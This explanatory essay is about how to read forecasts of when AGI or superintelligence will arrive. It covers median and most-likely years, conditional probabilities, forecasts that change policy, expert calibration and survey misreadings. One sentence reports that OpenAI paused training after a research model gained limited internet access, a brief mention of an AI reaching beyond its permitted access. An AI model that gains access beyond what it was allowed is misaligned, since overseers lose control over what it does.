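The most likely single year is 2027, because superintelligence can first arrive in a later year only if it has not arrived already. Yet a forecast of 2027 has an 80 percent chance of being wrong. The cumulative chance of arrival passes 50 percent in the fourth year and 90 percent in the eleventh.

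The median year also moves without anyone making a mistake. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, the same calculation gives 2031 instead of 2030. A reader's comment on Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* illustrates this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before rolling the 1.

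A constant yearly chance is unrealistic because AI keeps improving. But suppose the chance climbs steeply, from 5 percent in the first year to 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent in the next four, each assuming superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. The fourth year is then the most likely, but it still has only 27 percent of the total probability. To put more than half the probability in one year, a forecaster must be fairly sure both that superintelligence won't come earlier and that nothing will delay it.

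Real forecasts are usually wider than this. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord examines Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential terms and gets 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

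Ord loosely defines "transformative AI" as AI able to take over the world and double the rate of scientific progress. His own median date for it is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three to a hundred years away. He argues that a narrow range is unreasonable while well-informed people disagree so much, because anyone who gives one must think the others have almost no chance of being right. This is a good argument for most people, but weaker for someone who has evidence the others lack.

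In November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought it had enough evidence to favor a single year. Lifland and colleagues put more than half of their probability for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher on 2027. They thought this milestone was very close, and their forecast assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development.

### Disputes over the finish line

The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, made nine predictions in *AI predictions for 2027* (October 2026). Most describe an event that someone could check, such as Visa or Mastercard issuing a dispute rule for purchases by AI agents. The ninth reads in full "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI.

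The review's past predictions show how hard this will be to grade. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion without major alternatives, and later graded this as partly right, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". In 2025 it predicted that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish. Three groups reported discoveries, but the review again gave the prediction only partial credit because specialists did not broadly agree that the discoveries were significant.

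Some people think AGI is already here. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the release of the model GPT-6 Astra by saying "welcome to the AGI era". According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI* (2026), when a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman replied that AGI no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or a spiritual idea. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it.

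Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's test of how well AI copes with unfamiliar environments when it used the standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize said it did not claim that Astra was AGI. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了*, adds that Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems but 41.4 percent on a test of ordinary office processes. People can therefore disagree about whether AGI came in 2026, depending on whether they care more about mathematics or office work. Marcus predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Astra's results do not clearly prove him wrong.

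Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for the cloud, but once they reach the mist they may argue for an hour about whether they are inside it. A milestone this vague does little harm to a forecast of "some time this century" but ruins a forecast of "2027". A three-year argument about whether AGI has arrived hardly matters if it is forty years away, but if it may be only a year away, the argument could last longer than the time left before it arrives.

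The comparison also suggests that people will agree more readily about superintelligence than about AGI. They may agree about its abilities, but people who ask for a date often want to know about its effects, or about how long human decisions can still alter the outcome, which is another sense of "timeline" that Mowshowitz lists. Ord argued in an interview (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*) that a superintelligence might begin like an exceptionally bright graduate, without the experience to run a large company. He guessed that it would need six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs, depending on the job.

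### Decisions that change the date

The arrival of superintelligence is harder to predict than an eclipse because people can postpone it. OpenAI, for example, reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

Eleven days make no difference to a forecast in years, but the proposals of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could matter more. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. If superintelligence is five such steps away, the waits add up to between 10 and 15 months. They matter most if progress is fast, because a 90-day wait doubles the length of a three-month step but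 adds only a quarter to a one-year step. Amodei also wants governments to have the power to block risky training, and a block could last for any length of time.

The AI Futures Project imagines a much longer delay in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which action by the US and Chinese governments postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Still, the ten-year difference comes entirely from policy, so a forecaster can't determine which date to expect by measuring AI's abilities.

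A forecast can influence these decisions. When Lifland and colleagues published their November forecast, they also called for an industry-wide pause. If governments listen, the forecast will have helped to delay the milestone it predicted. An early date can also bring the milestone forward by persuading investors to spend more and rival companies to hurry.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome enough to make the forecast wrong. Suppose superintelligence has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody intervenes and a 10 percent chance if governments slow development. Suppose also that the probability of governments intervening equals the probability of arrival given in a leading forecast. Publishing a figure of 60 percent then makes the true chance 30 percent (0.4 × 60 plus 0.6 × 10), and publishing 30 percent makes it 45 percent. Only a published figure of 40 percent matches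 the true chance, and to find it the forecaster has to predict how politicians will react as well as how AI will develop.

Few forecasters have that much influence, and one who does can avoid the problem simply by publishing both original figures, 60 percent without intervention and 10 percent with it. Neither figure changes when governments act, but only one can be tested against events. If governments intervene, nobody will learn whether 60 percent was a good estimate.

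### What outsiders cannot see

Yudkowsky argues that an invention arrives when the best-informed people can build it, however far away it seems to everyone else. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw one in Chicago. Three months beforehand, Fermi understood how to produce it, but most physicists outside the project probably still thought it was decades away.

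AI companies also keep much of the best evidence private, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that if outsiders see no strong AI, that is still weak evidence that none exists. This is true, but the evidence gets weaker as companies keep more of their work private.

Insiders may not be able to name the year either, even without the secrecy that forces outsiders to give wide ranges. Wilbur Wright was an insider when he told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew in 1903. Huxiu reports that three OpenAI executives gave inconsistent accounts of how close the company was to AGI, including "by the end of the year" and "80 percent". Insiders can learn from a company's records how fast its models are improving, but not how many unsolved problems remain.

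### People with something to gain

Many people who give dates have a stake in the answer. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. Benaich (2026) states in *State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. Organisations that warn about AI get more attention if the danger seems near, while well-known sceptics protect their reputations if it seems far off.

None of this shows that anyone is insincere. People with an interest may also have better information, as the heads of AI companies do because they see new models first. Almost all forecasters have some interest, so discounting everyone who does would leave almost nobody.

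Track records are better evidence, but they also have to be interpreted carefully. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent if only full hits count. Marcus counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. His rate is higher partly because several of his predictions are that something won't happen, while the State of AI Report mostly makes the riskier prediction that something unusual will happen within a year. Someone who predicts every year that AGI won't arrive that year will be right 95 percent of the time if it arrives in the twentieth year, but will have given no warning of it.

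Forecasters also have an interest in not naming a year. Ord observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, and he expects *AI 2027* will face this complaint. A wide range of years protects a forecaster from ridicule, but it can also be honest, so it is worth checking whether the range comes with probabilities that could later prove inaccurate.

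### The case for stating dates

People who make plans need some idea of timing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to write and publish it, and that there is about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that period. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth, which is a small loss if the alternative projects would do much less good. For this calculation, Ord needs the probability of transformative AI by a particular date, and knowing the most likely year would not help.

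Which date matters depends on what someone is planning for. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argues that anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe should treat the year with a 10 percent chance of AGI as the deadline, since nobody would accept a 50 percent chance of being too late. Another advantage of the early date is that forecasters sometimes agree on it more closely. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, three forecasters gave nearly the same 10 percent dates for an automated coder, while their 90 percent dates were decades apart. But those three share a model, and among the five groups that 80,000 Hours compared, even the date for a 25 percent chance of AGI ranged from 2026 to 2047, partly because the groups answered in different years.

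Others think plans should work whatever the date. *Enough about AI timelines* advises people to choose measures that don't depend on the date, such as a pause, and to stop revising their strategy with every new model. Mowshowitz similarly says that a plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Few individuals can prepare for both cases, so Ord suggests that different people prepare for different dates. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* accepted Ord's wide range of dates but still thought most people should prepare for the early ones. To decide how many people should prepare for each period, someone has to estimate how likely superintelligence is to arrive in it.

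Numbers also let people check who was right. If the 20 percent chance for 2027 in the table above is right, a forecaster who answers "20 percent" can expect a squared-error score of 0.16. One who declares that it will happen in 2027 can expect 0.80, which is five times worse. A warning that superintelligence is "coming soon" can't be scored, because no year would prove it false. Kokotajlo has put numbers on his views since 2018, when they implied a median of about 2070. The AI Futures Project lists his past forecasts, so anyone can see how far he has moved.

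An essay quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom* makes a related complaint about warnings of AI catastrophe, objecting that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares don't offer a theory that data could refute. Part of the answer is that a claim about what superintelligence would do needs no date, just as an engineer can say that a bridge will fail under a certain load without knowing when that load will come. Yudkowsky thinks people can sometimes make such conditional claims, but can rarely make confident predictions of timing beyond a year or two. But the engineer can test a model of the bridge, and if a forecaster offers neither a date nor a test, other people have little to check.

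### Waiting for a clear signal

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argues against the idea that a government could do without dates and act once AGI is obviously near. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm matters less as evidence of fire than as a public signal that people can leave without looking foolish.

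Yudkowsky argues that AGI will arrive without a generally accepted warning sign, because people can explain away every advance that comes before it. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that AI had improved and partly that chess needed less intelligence than they had supposed. Experts also lack a clear idea of what would count as a sign. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of leading researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One suggested a score of 80 to 90 percent on a language test where AI had recently scored 50 to 60 percent, and within months a new method reached about 70 percent.

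Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, disagrees with Yudkowsky about how people respond to danger. Grace (2021) describes a rerun of the smoke experiment in which a real fire alarm rang and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. She thinks that alarms rarely determine whether people act, even in fires, and that people usually act on a risk as evidence builds up, discussion spreads and a few individuals accept the embarrassment of speaking first. She agrees that fear of looking foolish slows this down, but not that it stops everyone until it is too late. She leaves open whether there will be an alarm for AGI, and mainly argues that its absence matters less than Yudkowsky thinks.

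Events in September 2026 fit Grace's account fairly well, since Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off public alarm without any new technical result. He left with a public warning about the race to superintelligence, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed as millions of people learned that researchers routinely estimate the risk of extinction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, remarks that Coxon was repeating what others had said.

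Yudkowsky also wrote that there would never be a time "before the end" when people could call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. By November 2026, prominent researchers were openly calling it imminent. Either he was wrong about the social pressure or the end is close, and we can't tell which from the public reaction alone. He seems to have been right that the evidence would stay debatable, since specialists who had read the same METR report still disagreed about whether 2027 was likely.

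### What forecasters offer instead of a year

A careful forecaster names the milestone, gives probabilities for several years instead of a single date, and states any conditions. For example, a forecaster might say, "AI that beats top experts at all computer-based work has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2028, 50 percent by 2035 and 80 percent by 2060, if no government slows development." This works only if people repeat the whole statement, and Ord lists quoting one number and discarding the rest of the range among the 14 errors he sees most often.

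Some forecasters add signs to watch for. The State of AI Report, for example, predicts for 2027 that an autonomous team of AIs will set its own research agenda and beat human-led research on AI models, given equal time and computing power. Another sign would be an AI that can run a small business at a profit. Huxiu describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that lost $62,000 in its first four months, after the AI fell behind on the rent and granted staff leave too freely. Ord expects AI to gain this kind of skill slowly, because it can't run thousands of cafés to learn from their failures.

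A sign is most useful if the forecaster decides beforehand how much it should change the forecast. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 25 percent chance by 2030. They think the autonomous research team has a 60 percent chance of succeeding in 2027 if superintelligence is that close, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. Success should then raise their forecast to 50 percent, and failure should lower it to about 14 percent. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking AI researchers for such commitments in surveys, to make it harder for them to explain away the result.

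## What does "a 90 percent probability by a given year" mean?

Someone who gives superintelligence a 90 percent probability by 2075 thinks there is a nine in ten chance that it will arrive before the end of 2075. It could come next year, in 2040 or in December 2075.

The year in such a forecast is a deadline, and the forecaster may think superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in that exact year. Two people can also agree on the deadline but disagree about almost everything else, as in these two invented forecasts from December 2026.

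| By the end of | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 2% |
| 2040 | 75% | 12% |
| 2050 | 82% | 28% |
| 2060 | 86% | 50% |
| 2075 | 90% | 90% |

Nadia and Omar both give a 90 percent probability of superintelligence by 2075, but Nadia's median year is 2030 and Omar's is 2060. Nadia puts 4 percent on the years from 2061 to 2075, while Omar puts 40 percent on them. If superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2060, Omar's forecast would imply an 80 percent chance of arrival in the next 15 years (40 of his remaining 50 percentage points), and Nadia's would imply 29 percent (4 of her remaining 14).

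### What the other ten percent is for

In February 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90 percent sure of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. About half of the remaining 10 percent was for disruption, such as turmoil inside several companies or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. The other half was for a possible gap in ability. He had almost no doubt about tasks whose results a computer can check, such as coding, but slight doubt about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

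Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that no major disruption would occur. Under that assumption, Amodei would have excluded the 5 percent he assigned to disruption and divided 90 by the remaining 95, which gives about 95 percent. The same beliefs could therefore have led him to report either 90 or 95 percent, depending on whether he assumed no disruption.

Lokmat Times (2026) reports that Amodei also gave a "50-50" chance of such AI arriving in one to three years. The two figures are consistent if the even chance falls at three years and the yearly chance of arrival stays constant. The probability that the AI has not arrived then halves every three years, falling to about 10 percent after ten years. A reader who heard only "90 percent within ten years" might expect this AI around 2036, although Amodei thought it at least as likely as not by early 2029.

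### Ninety percent of the experts, or of the work

A percentage in an article about AI timelines is often a share of people rather than a probability. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) includes a summary line that begins "90% believe it's plausible". The wording is clearer on Our World in Data, the research website Roser founded: 90 percent of the experts gave a date for human-level AI within the next 100 years. Surveys usually ask each expert for the year by which they see a 50 percent chance of the event. If nine experts each give an event a 50 percent chance and a tenth gives it none, 90 percent of them have named a date, but the average probability across all ten is 45 percent.

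Readers can make the same mistake in the other direction with a 2016 survey by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. He asked fellows of a leading AI association when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence", without mentioning probabilities. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose "never".

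The last two figures add up to 92.5 percent, but that is the share of fellows who chose those answers, not the probability that superintelligence would take more than 25 years. A fellow who saw a 45 percent chance of it within 25 years would still have had to answer "more than 25 years". If everyone chose the period that held their median year, the group's average probability of superintelligence by 2041 could have been anything from about 4 to 41 percent, even counting every "never" as zero.

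Other percentages measure a share of the work, not a probability. Amodei complained to Patel that people had taken his prediction about AI writing 90 percent of code to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer software engineers. As he sees it, AI would first write 90 percent of the code, then all of it, then do 90 percent of everything engineers do today, including testing and writing memos, and then all of that. Even then, engineers could move on to new work such as managing the AI. Such percentages are also a poor guide to how long the rest will take, because the last 10 percent of a job can take longer than the first 90 percent.

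### The 2075 date

The date in "90 percent by 2075" is the median answer to a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey. HLMI here loosely means machines that can do most human professions. Müller and Bostrom wrote that AI would "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach human ability by then. Superintelligence was a separate question, and the median respondent gave it a 75 percent chance within 30 years of HLMI.

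We can combine the two answers. If HLMI has a 90 percent chance of existing by 2075, and superintelligence then has a 75 percent chance of following within 30 years, the chance of superintelligence by 2105 is at least 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68 percent. It could be higher because HLMI might arrive before 2075, leaving more than 30 years for superintelligence to follow, or might arrive after 2075 and still lead to superintelligence by 2105.

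The result depends heavily on which respondents are included. This table repeats the calculation for each of the survey's groups.

| Group | 90% chance of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Implied chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 2080 | 60% | At least 54% by 2110 |
| AGI conferences | 2065 | 90% | At least 81% by 2095 |
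| Greek association | 2093 | 55% | At least 50% by 2123 |
| Most cited authors | 2070 | 50% | At least 45% by 2100 |
| All | 2075 | 75% | At least 68% by 2105 |

Using the mean instead of the median also changes the result. The mean answer to the 30-year question was 62 percent rather than 75, which lowers the overall result from 68 to 56 percent. The mean date for a 90 percent probability was 2183, more than a century after the median.

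Estimating the chance of superintelligence by 2075 from the survey takes more assumptions. Suppose the 40 percent chance of HLMI arriving between 2041 and 2075 is spread evenly over those years, and the chance of superintelligence rises steadily after HLMI, reaching the survey's 10 percent after two years and 75 percent after 30, and then stays there. The chance of superintelligence by 2075 is then about 55 percent. On these assumptions, reporting the survey as "a 90 percent probability of superintelligence by 2075" overstates the chance by about 35 percentage points.

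### When years pass without the event

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2022. HLMI did not arrive by then, so the remaining probabilities had to be rescaled to add up to 100 percent, which is called renormalising. The forecaster subtracts the expired 10 percentage points from the probability of HLMI by any later year, then divides the result by the remaining 90 percent.

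The chance of HLMI by 2040 was 50 percent, but 10 points of that were for years that had passed without it, so the chance became 40/90, or 44 percent. The chance by 2075 fell only from 90 percent to 80/90, or 89 percent, because most of its probability lay in years still to come.

If 2026 also ends without HLMI, and the probability between 2022 and 2040 was spread evenly, about 19 percent of the original probability will have been assigned to years that have passed. The chance of HLMI then falls to 38 percent by 2040 and 88 percent by 2075, and the median moves from 2040 to about 2048.

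Whether HLMI exists yet depends partly on its definition. Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to specify whether "most professions" meant most existing professions or the ones most working people do. An AI that could do the work of a hundred kinds of office specialist, but not that of cleaners, drivers or nurses, might meet only the first definition.

Renormalising is correct, but it accounts only for the fact that the event has not happened yet. Doing it at the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, slightly lowers the probability of HLMI by 2040, yet the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a date 13 years earlier than before.

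Such evidence can easily outweigh the passing of time. The renormalised odds of HLMI by 2040 are 44 to 56. If the progress people then observe is three times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 132 to 56, or about 70 percent. The uneventful years to 2022 lowered the forecast by six points, and the evidence raised it by 26. Evidence of stalled progress would have lowered the forecast by more than the passing years did. The factor of three is a judgement, and disagreement about it explains much of the difference between forecasters who have read the same reports.

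### The 2050 date

The Forecasting Research Institute headed its summary of the LEAP experts' answers with "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but the 2050 date applies only if most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80 percent chance. To find the overall probability by any year, a reader has to multiply the conditional probability for that year by 80 percent.

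| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2058 | About 63% | About 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore thought it more likely than not that there would be no agreed AGI by 2050. The overall probability reaches 50 percent in about 2058, halfway between the dates for 50 and 75 percent in the middle column. It does not reach 90 percent in any year before 2100, because it stops at 80. The missing 20 percent includes AGI arriving after 2100, never arriving, or arriving without persuading most of the panel.

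These overall figures are approximate because they multiply one group median by another, and the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three panel members give AGI a 50, 80 and 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, in the same order, a 50, 20 and 90 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it happens at all. The two medians are 80 and 50, which multiply to 40 percent. But the members' overall probabilities for 2050 are 25, 16 and about 86 percent, with a median of 25. If the first and third members swapped their 2050 answers, the medians would still multiply to 40 percent, but the median overall probability would be 45. The 68 percent from Müller and Bostrom's survey is approximate for the same reason, and calculating an exact figure would require each person's answers.

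### How often do 90 percent claims come true?

All this arithmetic depends on the forecasters' percentages being accurate. Psychologists have tested such percentages on questions with known answers, mostly by asking people for a range that they are fairly sure contains the true value. A pair of AI dates forms the same kind of range. Müller and Bostrom's 10 and 90 percent dates, for example, imply an 80 percent chance that the true date falls between 2022 and 2075.

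Like Alpert and Raiffa's students, the participants in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* made their ranges too narrow. They set limits meant to hold 90 percent of the true values, but on average only about 30 to 35 percent fell inside. Most misses were overestimates, which the researchers connect with the scale having a lower limit but no upper one. Dates for future inventions also have a lower limit but no upper one, although nobody knows whether the result carries over to them.

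Experts do better in their own field but are still overconfident. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 93 experts and 1,459 non-experts gave a range for each of four outcomes that they were 75 percent sure would contain the true value. If they were well calibrated, their ranges would contain three of the four true values on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the non-experts' 0.5. Non-experts who were good with numbers managed only 0.7, so most of the experts' advantage probably came from knowing the subject. However, all four questions were about one pandemic, so a single wrong assumption could have spoiled several answers.

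The stated percentage may have little effect on the range a person gives. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes a study in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. Some gave 90 percent ranges, some 75 percent and some 50 percent, and the ranges were equally wide. An AI researcher asked for a 90 percent year may likewise just name one that feels late.

According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, earlier studies found that people set ranges that are far too narrow, but are well calibrated when they estimate the chance that a given range contains the true value. In the AI Impacts surveys, the later dates came from fixed-year questions, which ask for the probability of an event by a given year. Answering these is closer to judging a given range than to setting one. This is a reason to trust the later dates more, but a weak one, because the experiments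 did not involve events decades away.

The lack of feedback that Armstrong and Sotala saw as a weakness of AGI forecasts also affects calibration. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research on several occupations and reports that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback on their errors. Experts who turn out to be wrong often blame something other than their own judgement. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 41 of 157 experts gave at least one forecast of absolute certainty on questions meant to test their calibration. A single failure is enough to show that a forecast of 100 percent was too confident.

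Researchers who ask experts for estimates sometimes allow for overconfidence in advance. *Health Opportunity Costs*, a study of health spending, asked experts for 80 percent ranges because these typically show less overconfidence. Readers of a finished forecast can only adjust its probabilities afterward. They should lower a 90 percent probability and raise a 10 percent one, because an overconfident forecaster's probabilities are too close to 0 or 100 percent.

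One simple way to discount a forecast is to take the square root of its odds. A probability of 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Similarly, 10 percent becomes 25 percent, and 50 percent does not change. The invented forecast of "10 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2035, 90 percent by 2070" becomes "25 percent by 2028, 50 percent by 2035, 75 percent by 2070". If the chance that superintelligence has not arrived keeps halving every 35 years, as it does from 2035 to 2070, the discounted forecast does not reach 90 percent until about 2116.

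The square root is just an example of how strong the discount could be. A forecaster with a long and accurate record needs a smaller discount, and the studies of general knowledge would justify a larger one. Discounting should also make some dates earlier, because it applies to confidence that something will not happen. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. They were 97.7 percent sure that it would not happen, and the square-root rule would have raised the 2.3 percent to 13 percent.

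### What one miss can show

A calibrated forecaster's 90 percent claims fail one time in ten, so reaching 2076 without superintelligence would not prove a forecast of "90 percent by 2075" wrong. It would still be evidence that the forecaster was overconfident. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be calibrated or to be overconfident, with 90 percent claims that come true only 70 percent of the time. An overconfident forecaster is three times as likely to miss, so a miss raises the probability of overconfidence from 50 to 75 percent.

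A longer record changes this a lot. If the forecaster has already made 50 independent claims at 90 percent and 45 came true, the odds are about 340 to 1 in favour of calibration. If the next claim fails, the odds fall to about 110 to 1.

Smaller degrees of overconfidence are very hard to detect. A tester needs about 300 settled claims to have a good chance of telling a calibrated forecaster from one whose 90 percent claims come true 85 percent of the time. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* compares two statistical tests of experts' 90 percent ranges and warns that one of them may too often pass experts whose ranges contain the true value only 85 to 89 percent of the time.

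A forecast's 90 percent claim can also be correct even if the rest of the forecast is badly wrong. If superintelligence arrived in 2029, Omar's "90 percent by 2075" would be correct, even though he had given at most a 2 percent chance of it arriving that early.

### How readers misunderstand probabilities

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can mislead people who don't know what the percentage refers to. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on three out of ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where a majority chose this meaning. People in the four European cities considered it the least appropriate option. They most often thought it would rain for 30 percent of the time, and next most often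 that it would rain over 30 percent of the area.

People had heard such forecasts for years, but many evidently had to guess what the 30 percent was a percentage of. Readers of an AI forecast have to make the same guess, and they may think of "90 percent of experts" or "90 percent of tasks" more easily than nine possible futures out of ten.

Words are even less precise than numbers. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, has used "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent. David Budescu and colleagues tested how people read the panel's terms in 25 samples across 24 countries and 17 languages (*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, 2014). People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the researchers printed the numerical range beside the words. A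 newspaper that shortened Müller and Bostrom's "very likely (with 90% probability)" to "very likely" would probably lead readers to assume a lower probability.

Professionals who write such sentences misunderstand each other too. In 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official had asked him what odds this meant. Kent had in mind 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

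Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12. On that scale, a 90 percent forecast is "almost certain". The climate panel would place exactly 90 percent on the border between "likely" and "very likely". Anyone translating a number into words has to say whose scale they are using, so it is easier to keep the number.

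Readers also have mixed feelings about ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an early experiment in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it, though the range is at least as likely to be right. Other participants, asked which statement made them more sceptical, also picked the precise one. For weather and climate, where people expect a lot of variation, they trusted ranges more than single figures. How readers react to "2027" compared with "between 2027 and 2070" may depend on whether they think of AI as something engineers schedule or as something that varies a lot, like the weather.

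### Questions to ask about a forecast

These questions bring out most of the information that a short report of a forecast leaves out:

- Which event does the forecast cover, and how does the forecaster define it?
- Is the percentage a probability, a share of experts or a share of the work?
- Is the year a deadline, a median, the most likely year or the earliest plausible one?
- What does the forecaster assume about wars, laws and deliberate delays?
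- Does the figure come from one person or from the middle of a group, and how much did the group disagree?
- How often have the forecaster's other claims at this level of confidence come true?

On 19 November 2026, the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), whose headline continues "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The headline is too short to define superintelligence, a demanding milestone, and it gives no percentage. "May" would be accurate whether the experts thought the chance was 5 percent or 60 percent. "As soon as" refers to the earliest plausible date, which for many forecasters is closer to the year by which they see a 10 percent chance than to their median year.

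The word "experts" could mean three people or three hundred. Six months earlier, the typical LEAP expert gave a lower milestone only a 40 percent chance of being reached by 2050. The headline also gives no conditions, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts from the same month are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. The quotation "I was seriously wrong" suggests that at least one person had changed their mind, so a reader would want to know what that person predicted before and why they changed it.

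With those details added from the AI Futures Project's figures, the headline might have read, "Forecasting group sees a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that matches top experts by the end of 2027, if nobody slows it down." That forecast is for a milestone below superintelligence.
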